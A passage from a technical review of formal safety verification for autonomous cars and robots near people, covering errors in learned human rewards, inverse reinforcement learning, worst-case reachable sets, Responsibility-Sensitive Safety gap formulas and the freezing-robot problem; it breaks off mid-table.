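Guarantees from rollouts differ from the proofs in the game mostly in how they treat the disturbance. The equation for V covers every sequence of errors in W(x), but a rollout contains only one. Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work, and their examples have no disturbance. Hu trains an adversary to cause collisions and uses it in every run, which is a harder test than random errors, but the certified 97.34 per cent holds only for that adversary. Hu expects, from empirical observation, that less aggressive opponents will cause no more failures, but a different strategy could exploit a weakness that the trained adversary never found.

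## Why a person with an unknown goal does not fit an error bound

Unlike Hu's simulated pedestrian, most real people are just trying to get somewhere. A controller given their destinations could predict their movements far better than one that assumes the worst. In practice, the controller has a learned reward, an estimate of the person's reward function made from data. The obvious next step is to treat the difference between the true and learned rewards as a model error, bound it, and apply the methods described so far.

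A small error in the estimate of a person's goal can cause a large error in their predicted behaviour. The person also reacts to the controller, so an error measured with one controller may be different with the next. Recorded behaviour fits many goals, and formal methods for reasoning about agents with goals require those goals as input.

### From an error in the goal to an error in behaviour

Suppose the human driver in the lane change is 40 metres behind and closing at 5 m/s. The driver can either yield, braking at 3 m/s² after 1.4 seconds as the UN regulation assumes, or go first, holding 30 m/s to get past. The learned reward is 1.00 for yielding and 0.98 for going first, so the model predicts that the driver will yield.

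Let δ be the largest gap between the true reward and the learned reward over all courses of events. At δ = 0.01, the true values of yielding and going first may both be 0.99. If δ is any larger, their order can reverse. At δ = 0.011, for example, yielding might be worth 0.989 and going first 0.991, so a rational optimiser with that reward goes first.

After five seconds, the gap between the cars is 28.8 metres if the driver yields and 15 metres if the driver goes first, so a wrong prediction is off by 13.8 metres however close the two rewards are. If one driver values yielding at 1.0001 and going first at 1.0000, and another has the opposite values, their rewards differ by only 0.0001 but their positions differ by 13.8 metres, a ratio of 138,000 metres per unit of reward. If the rewards differ by 0.000001, the ratio is 13.8 million. Because the ratio grows without limit as the difference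 in rewards shrinks, no finite Lipschitz constant, meaning a limit on the ratio of output change to input change, can link the goal to the trajectory.

Several of the earlier methods depend on a limit of this kind. The small-gain condition needs a finite gain, and the bounds on learned dynamics need a finite norm or a limited rate of change. A person choosing between two options behaves more like the pilot who pushes the stick from stop to stop, responding only to the sign of the input.

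More data narrows the range of gaps in which the model can wrongly predict whether a driver yields. Suppose the learned value of going first rises by 0.01 for every metre the gap is below 40 metres, and the model predicts that drivers yield at gaps above 38 metres and go first below that. With δ = 0.01, drivers may actually switch anywhere between 36 and 40 metres. Reducing δ to 0.001 narrows this band to between 37.8 and 38.2 metres, but inside it the predicted braking can still be wrong by the full 3 m/s².

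Some choices are easier to handle because their value has a single smooth peak. Suppose the learned value of braking at a m/s² is 1 − 0.1 · (a − 3)² for a driver who has already decided to yield. A different level of braking can be the driver's true favourite only if its learned value is within 2δ of the best. At δ = 0.01, the true favourite lies within 0.45 m/s² of the predicted one, which is a usable error bound. At δ = 0.0001, it lies within 0.045 m/s². There is still no finite Lipschitz constant, because the error shrinks only with the square root of δ. Following another car at a steady distance may work like this, but merging and crossing an intersection often involve a choice between separate options.

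### What noise in the choice changes

Perfect optimisers are a poor model of people, so most researchers assume noisy rationality instead. A noisily rational person takes better options more often but sometimes takes worse ones. For two options, the standard formula is

P(going first) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · (value of yielding − value of going first)))

where β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and as β grows the person approaches a perfect optimiser. The next table compares the learned values with true values that are the other way round, which requires δ = 0.02:

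| β | P(going first), learned values | P(going first), values swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 500 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 |

The probabilities change smoothly, so a finite constant now exists. An error of δ in the reward changes the probability by at most βδ/2. At β = 10 and δ = 0.02, this bound is 0.1, which is informative. At β = 500 and the same δ, it is 5, which is uninformative because a probability can't change by more than 1.

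Even at β = 10, this constant limits an error in probability, whereas a safety proof must hold for every allowed sequence of actions. Both options have a probability above zero at every finite β, so both trajectories belong in the error bound W. Leaving out the less likely one turns the proof into a statement about probabilities. If a fleet makes 10,000 such lane changes a day, then at β = 500 the other driver would go first about once every two days.

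### The person reacts to the controller

Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia (2019), in *Verifying Robustness of Human-Aware Autonomous Cars*, write the human's actions as a function of the robot's plan:

u_H*(x, u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

Here x is the starting state, u_R the robot's planned actions, u_H the human's actions, and R_H the learned reward. The prediction and its error therefore both depend on the robot's planned actions.

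Suppose a team tests two controllers. The assertive one starts to move over early, which makes going first unattractive to the driver behind. The hesitant one waits at the lane marking. Yielding is worth 1.00 to the driver in both cases, and the model always undervalues going first by 0.02:

| Controller | Going first, learned | Going first, true | Prediction | Actual behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
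| Assertive | 0.90 | 0.92 | yields | yields |
| Hesitant | 0.99 | 1.01 | yields | goes first |

With the assertive controller, the team could record a thousand encounters without a wrong prediction. If the team then makes the car more cautious, the predictions are off by 13.8 metres, even though neither the driver's goal nor the error in the learned goal has changed.

Errors in a model of the plant can also depend on the controller's action. A car's brakes may fall further short of the model when the car brakes hard, and an engineer can measure this at each speed and braking level. A driver, however, responds to what the other car seems likely to do over the next few seconds, which depends on that car's whole policy. An error bound for the driver would need that policy as an argument, along with data for every policy under consideration. Installing a safety filter computed from W also changes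 how the car behaves, and the drivers in the original data were reacting to a car without the filter.

Planning makes the error more likely to matter. The controller that Sadigh and her colleagues describe searches for the plan with the highest reward, given the predicted response. If a tighter merge saves time and the model predicts that the driver will still yield, the planner chooses the tighter merge. It can keep tightening the merge until the predicted driver only just yields, and then a tiny error in the goal is enough that the real driver does not.

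### Estimating a goal from behaviour

If small errors matter this much, the learned reward has to be very accurate. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. In an early formal treatment, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell assume that the behaviour is optimal and find that many reward functions usually make the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero for everything always does so, because it makes every action equally good. To choose among the candidates, they look for a reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but nothing guarantees that people have such rewards.

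Maximum-entropy estimation, which Sadigh and her colleagues use, instead assumes that drivers are noisily rational, so the probability of each trajectory is proportional to exp(R_H), where R_H is the driver's reward. They choose the reward that makes the recorded trajectories most likely. Their reward is a weighted sum of five features, including lane position, heading, speed and distance to other cars. They note that the result may differ from a driver's true reward because the true reward may not be a weighted sum, the designers may have left out a feature, or the driver on the road may differ from those in the recordings.

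The yield-or-go example shows what such data can determine. Suppose 88 of 100 recorded drivers yield and 12 go first. The best fit has

β · (value of yielding − value of going first) = ln(88/12) ≈ 2

Values of 1.00 and 0.98 with β = 100 fit these counts, and so do 1.00 and 0.80 with β = 10. The two fits predict the same choices in this situation. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that assuming the wrong β does not change the order in which the learned reward ranks policies. But β does affect how to read δ, because the choice can flip once δ exceeds 0.01 on the first scale and 0.1 on the second. A claim that δ is 0.05 therefore has no meaning until the analyst fixes the scale.

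A different ambiguity arises when the recordings cover too few situations. A driver who slows down just before an exit may be making room for another car or preparing to leave the motorway. Both goals fit the recording, but they lead to different predictions after the exit. More varied data can help. For agents with a particular form of noisy rationality, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that observing an agent pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, resolves the ambiguity. (A discount factor is a number below 1 that multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay.) Their result requires the observer to know how the person turns a goal into actions.

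### Goals and mistakes look alike

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that requirement. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is whatever process turns the reward into behaviour, including all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour. A driver who yields could then be any of these:

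| Planner | Reward for yielding | Reward for going first |
|---|---|---|
| picks the best option | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| picks the worst option | −1.00 | −0.98 |
| yields regardless of the reward | 0 | 0 |

If a person's planner is unknown, any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour. Observing the person in more environments does not necessarily remove this ambiguity.

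Preferring simple explanations does not rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward. Reversing the signs of both adds almost nothing to the program, so the second row of the table is about as simple as the first. A planner that ignores the reward is among the simplest of all, because its program contains little more than the behaviour itself. They also conjecture, with informal support, that the explanation people would consider reasonable is much more complicated, since it has to specify every bias and its strength. Even without this conjecture, the sign reversal is enough to show that a preference for simplicity fails.

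They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which define what counts as a sensible goal or a mistake. Behaviour alone cannot confirm these assumptions, but people make them about one another all the time.

How much this affects a safety proof depends on what data the controller has. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows what the person does in every state, and so can predict the person without knowing the goal. Real recordings cover only some states, and the controller must predict behaviour in the rest using an assumed planner. If a lorry close behind makes braking dangerous, a driver who picks the best option may go first, while one who always yields will brake anyway. A controller that assumes the wrong planner can then predict the wrong trajectory, however much data the team collected in lighter traffic.

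### When the assumed behaviour is slightly wrong

No model of human behaviour is exact, so it matters how a small error in the planner affects the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves a negative and a positive result on this question.

The negative result applies when actions are continuous, such as a choice of acceleration. For any set of recordings and any allowed error in the behaviour model, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that error but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible. Hong et al. construct such a person by greatly raising the probability of exactly the recorded actions, in ranges so narrow that the overall distribution hardly changes. Real drivers are unlikely to prefer braking at exactly 2.7134 m/s², and Hong et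 al. also consider the construction unrealistic.

The positive result excludes such spikes. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be a strongly concave function of the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that an action that has become less popular as a reward rises cannot become popular again as it rises further. Under this condition,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · D

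where c measures how strongly curved the function is, and D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the real choice probabilities are from the assumed ones. Improving the behaviour model lowers D and therefore the bound.

For yield-or-go at β = 10, c is about 24. Suppose yielding is worth 1.00 to drivers and going first 0.98, but they go first in 52 per cent of encounters instead of the expected 45, perhaps because some of them do not notice the indicator. D is then about 0.01, and the theorem limits the typical error to about 0.029. The estimate for going first is 1.008, an error of 0.028, which nearly reaches the bound. This error is larger than the true difference of 0.02 between the options, so the learned reward is higher for going first even though drivers prefer to yield.

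Hong and her colleagues also tested the relationship in simulated navigation tasks and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The ten people who played it tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The experimenters trained a program to imitate these players and then inferred the pad's position from its behaviour, using assumed models that ranged from a nearly perfect player to the imitation itself. The closer the assumed model was to the imitation, the smaller the error. This is good evidence that better human models lead to more accurate inferred rewards. But the case was favourable because only one number was unknown, and the theorem assumes that the data identify the reward uniquely.

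Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion because they allow any reward function. They define a distance between rewards that is 0 if two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 if the rewards are exact opposites. They prove that if the assumed discount factor or dynamics are wrong by any amount, the inferred reward can be at a distance of 0.5 from the true one, and they describe rewards that far apart as nearly unrelated.

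The inferred size of a delayed reward depends heavily on the assumed discount factor. Suppose a driver is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a larger one in five seconds, or 50 steps of a tenth of a second. If the driver's discount factor is 0.99 per step, the later reward must be 1.65. An observer who assumes 0.98 infers 2.75 instead.

For the general result, suppose we add k · (γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)) to the reward, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor. Over a long run, the discounted additions cancel except for the first term, which the person cannot influence, so behaviour does not change. With a slightly different discount factor γ′, they no longer cancel, and the remainder is proportional to k · (γ − γ′). Since k can be arbitrarily large, even a tiny difference between γ and γ′ can hide a huge error in the reward.

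A restricted family of rewards, such as weighted sums of five features, may exclude these extreme cases. Skalse and Abate mention this possibility but point out that the family must still contain the true reward.

They also prove that no continuous behaviour model protects against small errors in the observed behaviour, because some people are almost indifferent. At β = 10, a driver who values yielding by 0.0002 more than going first will go first 49.95 per cent of the time, and a driver with the opposite preference will do so 50.05 per cent of the time. Telling them apart takes about a million encounters. Confusing them is harmless when predicting this one choice, since the probabilities are practically the same, but it can matter if the controller uses the learned reward to predict behaviour in a new situation or in response to a new policy.

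Chan, Critch and Dragan compared several kinds of simulated irrationality in *Human irrationality* (2021). When the observer wrongly assumed noisy rationality with β = 10, the loss in accuracy far exceeded the differences that the irrationalities caused. In one case, the simulated person looked at most four steps ahead and so never saw a distant reward. The observer took the person's failure to head for it as a sign that they did not want it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a finding by Freedman and colleagues that wrong assumptions about the available options can be catastrophic for inference. On the road, a driver who never saw the merging car did not choose between yielding and going first, but a learning program would count the encounter as evidence of a preference.

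### Formal methods that start from a goal

Some formal methods do model agents that pursue goals. Rational verification checks whether a property holds when every agent acts in its own interest. This behaviour is usually modelled as a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) presents EVE, a tool whose user supplies a model of the system, a goal for each agent and the property to check. The goals and the property are written in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. EVE then determines whether the property holds in some equilibrium, or in every one.

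A small game shows where an unknown goal causes trouble. In each cell, the first number is the self-driving car's reward and the second is the human driver's:

| | Driver yields | Driver goes first |
|---|---|---|
| Car merges | 1, 1.00 | −10, 0.98 |
| Car waits | 0, 0.50 | 0, 1.20 |

If neither side acts at random, the game has two equilibria. In one, the car merges and the driver yields. In the other, the car waits and the driver goes first. The property "the car never merges while the driver goes first" holds in both, so the system passes.

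Swapping the driver's two values in the top row makes going first worth 1.00 and yielding 0.98. The only remaining equilibrium is then the one where the car waits, and the system passes again. But a car designed for the first game may merge, and a driver with the second set of values will then go first. This outcome is not an equilibrium of either game, so checking the equilibria of both games does not reveal it. An equilibrium assumes that the car has predicted the driver correctly, because each strategy in it is the best reply to what the others actually do.

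The assumption is more natural for software agents, whose designers can look up the goals. Even then, the calculation can take very long. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues note in *On computational tractability for rational verification* that the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete when the property is a formula in linear temporal logic. In the worst case, computing time can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is about 4 billion at n = 5 and 18 quintillion at n = 6. The problem is easier when the goals are long-run average rewards. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (2022) shows that the memory needed to determine whether some equilibrium satisfies such a property then grows only polynomially.

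Recent work adds error bounds to the environment in such games, but not to the players' goals. He and Parker (2026), in *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, let each transition probability lie anywhere in an interval. For example, the chance that a car skids might be between 5 and 10 per cent. Their program computes what the players can achieve in the worst case, including in equilibrium. Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, also allow errors in the transition probabilities. They ask whether a group of agents can guarantee a property against adversaries, so they don't need to know what the other agents want.

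Another approach is to verify the optimiser itself. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) studies controllers that choose actions by gradient descent. At each time step, the controller sets all planned actions to zero, then adjusts them a fixed number of times, each time moving a little in the direction that lowers a cost (a reward with its sign reversed). The method treats each adjustment as an extra step of the closed loop and encloses the results in Taylor models, so it covers what the program computes even when this is not the best possible plan.

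Le and colleagues computed reachable sets for a two-dimensional quadcopter whose controller makes five improvements per time step. This took 71 minutes for starting positions that varied by a fiftieth of a millimetre in each direction. The same computation for a pole on a cart, with eight improvements per step, took almost five and a half hours. The formula for the gradient of the first action for the cart has more than 31,000 terms in the numerator.

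A person modelled this way would not switch quite as abruptly as a perfect optimiser, because a fixed number of small improvements turns a small change in the cost into a finite change in the action. That change can still be very large. If each improvement multiplies a small difference by 1.5 near the tipping point between two options, five improvements multiply it by 7.6 and fifty by more than 600 million.

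The method also needs the cost function, the horizon, the size of each improvement and the starting guess, all of which an engineer can read from the controller's code but not from a driver. In principle, an analyst could include the driver's cost weights in the calculation as unknown constants, but the computing times for these tiny starting sets suggest that this would be difficult. The analyst would also still need to know how large the error in the weights could be.

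### The bound that does not need a goal

An analyst can still include a person's actions in the error bound W, and the bound is sound if it contains every physically possible action. If a car can't brake harder than 9 m/s² or accelerate faster than 4 m/s², its driver stays within these limits whatever their goal, even if they act irrationally or react to the controller, so the proof doesn't need a learned reward.

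The objection to such a bound is that it leads to excessive caution. Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, call the resulting predictions overly conservative. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which every driver in the world conspires to kill a car's passenger and the safest strategy is to leave the car locked in the garage.

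Using a smaller bound requires a reason to think the person will not take the actions it excludes. A learned reward can provide that reason, but only if δ is known and the learned value of those actions is more than 2δ below that of the best action. In the lane change, the learned values of yielding and going first differ by 0.02, so δ would have to be under 0.01.

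## Assuming the worst of the person

If we treat the person's action as the disturbance w, every method for bounded disturbances still applies, including the game that gives the safe set. It is hard, however, to choose limits on the person's actions. They should include what people really do, but if they are too wide, the robot may have no safe move.

### Everywhere a person could be

The full forward reachable set of a person contains every position they could be in at a given time. Bansal and colleagues use a model in which a pedestrian walks at a fixed speed v and can turn in any direction at any moment. After τ seconds, the pedestrian can be anywhere in a disc of radius v · τ. At 1.5 m/s, an average walking speed, the radius is 3 metres after two seconds and 6 metres after four.

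The planner compares positions at the same moment, so the robot must stay out of the two-second disc at two seconds and out of the four-second disc at four. It may drive through a spot that the person could reach only later. Because the disc would soon fill the room without new measurements, the robot then measures the person's position again, starts a new disc there and makes a new plan.

Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s, and a pedestrian stands 6 metres to the side of a point that the car will pass in two seconds. The pedestrian's assumed top speed decides whether the car may carry on. The speeds below come from a literature review that the engineering association IEEE (2022) summarised in slides on a standard for such assumptions:

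| Assumed top speed | Where the figure comes from | Reach in 2 s | May the car carry on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 m/s | fastest walk in a laboratory | 3.6 m | yes |
| 4.0 m/s | fastest jog in the same laboratory | 8 m | no |
| 12.4 m/s | fastest run in the review | 24.8 m | no |

The last figure is about as fast as any human has ever run.

A car has more momentum, so its reachable set starts narrow and widens with the square of time. A driver at 30 m/s who can brake at 9 m/s² and accelerate at 4 m/s² will travel between 25.5 and 32 metres in one second, and between 49.5 and 108 metres in three. If the driver can also accelerate sideways at 4 m/s², the car can move a full lane to the left or right in about 1.3 seconds.

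Braking keeps the robot out of these sets only temporarily. The car in the pedestrian example, braking at 5 m/s², stops 10 metres short of the crossing point, but a jogger could run up and touch the car less than a second later. A provable property has to be weaker, for example that the car never touches a person while it is moving.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a car on a motorway with other cars on all sides. Any of them could swerve into it, and nothing the car in the middle does can rule that out. A safety proof for motorway driving therefore has to assume more about the other drivers than that they obey the laws of physics.

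### A scripted driver and a pilot with choices

The narrowest assumption is that the other person follows a script. In the cruise-control benchmark of Sasaki and colleagues, the car ahead follows a fixed braking command of −2 (roughly 2 m/s²). It starts at about 32 m/s, and the car behind starts at least 79 metres back at about 30 m/s. For five seconds, the rear car's neural network must keep a gap of at least 10 metres plus the distance the car travels in 1.4 seconds, or about 52 metres at its starting speed. All four tools verified this, each in 3.2 seconds or less.

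The result is less impressive than it looks, because a controller that ignored the leading car altogether would also pass. In five seconds the leading car covers about 139 metres. A car behind it that held its speed would cover 151 and still be about 67 metres back. If the command were −8, the leading car would stop after 79 metres and the car that held its speed would be only about 7 metres behind it. The network may well handle that case too, but to prove safety for drivers who brake as they like, an analyst would have to replace the script with a range of commands and let the driver pick any of them at every moment.

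The aircraft benchmark mentioned earlier goes part of the way, since most advisories leave the pilot a choice of three accelerations. The aircraft is descending towards another, which is between 129 and 133 feet below it, and the two must stay at least 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. CORA gave these verdicts for the benchmark's four initial climb rates:

| Initial climb rate | Always the middle acceleration | Always the worst acceleration |
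|---|---|---|
| −19.5 ft/s | verified | verified |
| −22.5 ft/s | verified | falsified |
| −25.5 ft/s | falsified | falsified |
| −28.5 ft/s | falsified | falsified |

CROWN-Reach gave the same eight verdicts. A hand calculation shows how small the difference between the two columns is. It assumes that the networks' advisory is to stop descending from the first second on, so the pilot may pull up at 8.05, 9.39 or 10.73 ft/s². Starting from 129 feet and −22.5 ft/s, the middle choice brings the aircraft to within 102.8 feet of each other, and the weakest to within 97.7 feet. The same calculation reproduces the other six verdicts.

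"Worst" here means that the pilot follows one fixed rule, always choosing the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer. The specification requires safety under every possible choice, which neither column establishes. A pilot who pulls hard at first and gently later might receive different advisories from one who is gentle throughout. Ten steps with three choices each give 59,049 possible sequences. CORA took 0.12 seconds to verify the one sequence it checked under the "worst" rule, so checking them all one by one would take about two hours.

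All three choices also assume that the pilot obeys at once. A pilot who keeps descending at 19.5 ft/s for two seconds is only 90 feet above the other aircraft, even though this is the gentlest start in the table.

### How hard the car ahead may brake

Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, propose limits between the script and the laws of physics. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), treats the legal duty of care as a set of assumptions about the worst that other road users will reasonably do. For a car that follows another in the same lane, it requires a gap of

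v_r · ρ + a · ρ²/2 + (v_r + a · ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may still accelerate at up to a, and afterwards it brakes at b or harder. B is the hardest braking assumed of the front car. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers before it stops.

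Let both cars travel at 30 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and b = 4 m/s². The rear car needs 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 = 135.4 metres to stop. The gap it must keep then depends only on B. The last column shows how many cars 4.5 metres long could pass a point in one lane each hour if all of them kept that gap:

| Hardest braking of the car ahead | Gap needed | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 22.9 m | 3,900 |
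| 6 m/s² | 60.4 m | 1,700 |
| 8 m/s² | 79.1 m | 1,300 |
| 10 m/s² | 90.4 m | 1,100 |
| no limit | 135.4 m | 800 |

If B has no limit, the rear car has to treat every car ahead as if it were already standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that this rules out a normal flow of traffic.

The required gap has the same formula as in the motorway proof described earlier, and the proof is again by induction. When the gap becomes too short, the rear car must respond within ρ and then brake at b or harder until it has stopped or the gap is long enough again. The formula guarantees that the cars do not touch during any such episode. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises the rule in the same theorem prover, KeYmaera X, and proves that no collision occurs. It then derives program code from the verified model in steps that preserve the proof.

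The induction fails if the front car brakes harder than B. Suppose the rear car keeps a 22.9-metre gap, calculated with B as 4 m/s², and the driver ahead brakes at 8 m/s². If the rear car responds with the least braking the rule allows, it hits the front car after 2.8 seconds at a closing speed of 14 m/s, or about 50 km/h.

RSS also changes the property being guaranteed, from a car never being in an accident to the car never causing one. If every road user kept to the assumptions and responded properly, there would be no accidents. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters, because B determines both how much traffic a road can carry and which crashes count as somebody else's fault.

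They also reject a stricter reading of the duty of care, under which a car may change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust. They argue that such a car would block traffic in most places. The UN formula for lane changes likewise relies on the driver behind to brake.

### When every path is blocked

Cautious assumptions can stop a robot completely in a crowd. Trautman and Krause (2010) named this the freezing-robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner finds every way forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours, even though a usable path typically exists.

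Trautman (2013) argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that better predictions alone cannot solve the problem. When the robot predicts each person separately, the areas they might occupy grow until they cover the floor. But the problem remains even if the robot knows exactly where each of n people will walk. Its best plan is then the path between n fixed tracks with the lowest total penalty for length and collisions. As n grows, the tracks fill the available space and the lowest penalty rises without limit. For example, a few people walking shoulder to shoulder can block a corridor.

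People get through crowds anyway because they make room for one another. In recordings that Trautman analysed, a group walking side by side spread out to let someone pass in the opposite direction. A planner that predicts each person's path without considering the robot's effect on it can't find such a gap, because the gap opens only when the others respond.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested the idea in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. They collected 488 runs, with different planners and human operators, in which the robot had to travel 6 metres through unscripted crowds. They counted a run as unsafe, and an operator stopped the robot, if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. A planner that ignored cooperation was unsafe in 63 per cent of 126 runs. It often sent the robot creeping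 along the walls, where its steering was too imprecise. A planner that modelled people and the robot as making room for each other was unsafe in 19 per cent of 108 runs.

A third planner drove straight towards the goal and slowed down or stopped whenever a collision looked too likely. It had no unsafe runs, but above 0.55 people per square metre it stopped moving forward altogether.

None of these planners used full reachable sets, so the experiment is indirect evidence about worst-case analysis. The geometry suggests that reachable sets would do worse. The robot needed half a second to stop from full speed. In that time, a person walking at 1.5 m/s can reach any point in a disc of 1.8 square metres. At 0.55 people per square metre, the discs add up to 97 per cent of the floor area. If people are positioned at random, the discs overlap and leave about 38 per cent of the floor free. After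 one second of walking, only 2 per cent is free, even before allowing for the robot's width.

Later work has reduced freezing without removing its cause. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts the zone where pedestrians would box the robot in and steers the robot around it early. The paper reports over 80 per cent less freezing in challenging scenarios. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats Trautman's conclusion that dense crowds require a model of joint avoidance. Such a model is an assumption about how people behave, which worst-case analysis was meant to avoid. Trautman also warns against the opposite assumption, that everyone will give way, because it would make the robot aggressive and possibly dangerous.

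### Writing down what is "reasonably foreseeable"

If the limits on a person's behaviour have to be tighter than what is physically possible, somebody has to choose them. IEEE 2846, a standard published in April 2022, lists the assumptions about other road users that a developer of automated driving systems must consider. IEEE's slides define reasonably foreseeable behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For example, a pedestrian could technically run at a sprinter's speed, but on most streets this almost never happens.

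For each traffic situation, the standard names the quantities that need a limit. For a vehicle ahead, the developer needs its hardest braking. For a vehicle behind, the developer needs its strongest acceleration, weakest braking and longest response time, much as in the lane change. The slides show these limits as symbols, without numbers.

The standard's limits also cover unlawful behaviour, such as pedestrians crossing against the signal and drivers ignoring the right of way. A proof that assumes everyone obeys the traffic lights would therefore leave out behaviour that the standard treats as foreseeable.

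Developers have to find the values themselves. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) applied the standard's method to driving data and derived limits from it. The next driver may exceed anything in the sample, and the same problem arises with the ten pilots whose delays were used to set a weight. IEEE's *WG*, the web page of the group behind the standard, says that a companion document from 2024 gives guidance on choosing and validating values. It also says that the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee overall safety.

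Regulators have occasionally set the worst case to assume. The IEEE slides quote a German rule that lets an automated car assume vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². With that limit and the other values used above, RSS requires a gap of 90 metres.

The newest international rules rely more on argument. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as UN Regulation No. 185. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a blog post by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, describes the benchmark in a related UN text as a competent human driver who prevents what is "reasonably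 foreseeable and preventable". That phrase gives no figure for how hard the car ahead may brake, so a manufacturer that relies on a formal proof still has to choose one and defend it.

### What the limits assume about people

The main argument for worst-case analysis is that it doesn't depend on psychology, because physical limits hold whatever the person wants and however the other car behaves. Statistical evidence lacks this advantage. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that showing a fatality rate of one per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that the count would restart after every change to the planning software. They see the same weakness in simulators, because one that predicts accidents accurately for one driving policy may not model how human drivers react to the next.

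The argument weakens once the assumed limits are tighter than the physical ones. If a car can brake at 10 m/s² and the analyst assumes 8, the proof depends on a claim about what its driver will do. That claim is simpler than a theory of the driver's goals, and observers can check it by counting how often drivers exceed 8 m/s². But the count can change when the controller changes. On a busy motorway, drivers are more likely to cut in front of a car that leaves a 79-metre gap, and one who does may then brake at a distance that was rare in the earlier data.

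Worst-case analysis that assumes only physical limits on a person's movement is most useful where the machine has enough space, as in a warehouse aisle, or can stop within a few centimetres. In a crowd or on a motorway, an analyst has to assume narrower limits and accept some chance that people will break them. A controller can also tighten the limits for a particular person as it observes them, but the result then depends on how it interprets those observations.

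When a person exceeds an assumed limit, the controller can at least measure it. A car with a good radar can detect within a fraction of a second that the vehicle ahead is braking at 8 m/s² instead of 4, whereas an error in a learned reward may stay hidden until the person's actions reveal it. In the RSS example, the rear car crashed because it braked at only 4 m/s², the least the rule allows. If it can brake at 8 m/s² and does so after the same half-second, it stops 3.8 metres short of the car in front.

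## Checking every goal close to the learned one

A model based only on physical limits on braking and acceleration includes every driver, even one who wants to crash. A learned reward can exclude that driver, but only if the analysis allows for errors in the reward. In *Verifying Robustness of Human-Aware Autonomous Cars*, Sadigh and colleagues consider every reward function within a distance δ of the learned one and search for the human behaviour that is worst for the self-driving car. They repeat the search for different values of δ to estimate how large the error has to be before a collision becomes possible.

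### A plan that contains a prediction

The robot and the human both act on the state, so the next state is f(x, u_R, u_H). The robot's own reward R_R, which covers making progress and avoiding collisions, also depends on both. To choose a plan, the robot therefore solves one optimisation inside another:

u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

As before, u_H*(x, u_R) is the human reply with the highest learned reward R_H. The robot predicts this reply for each candidate plan and uses it to score the plan. It replans after every step, as in model-predictive control.

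Sadigh derives this scheme by simplifying a two-player game. The full game is intractable for continuous actions, and people tend not to play Nash equilibria in everyday tasks. In the simplified version, the human responds to the robot's plan but does not try to influence it. The robot can then calculate how a small change in its plan would affect the human's response, and improve the plan in close to real time.

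Suppose a self-driving car reaches an intersection as another driver approaches from the right. If the car waits, its reward is 0.3 whatever the driver does. If it crosses, the rewards depend on the driver's reply:

| Driver's reply | Learned reward of the driver | Reward of the car |
|---|---|---|
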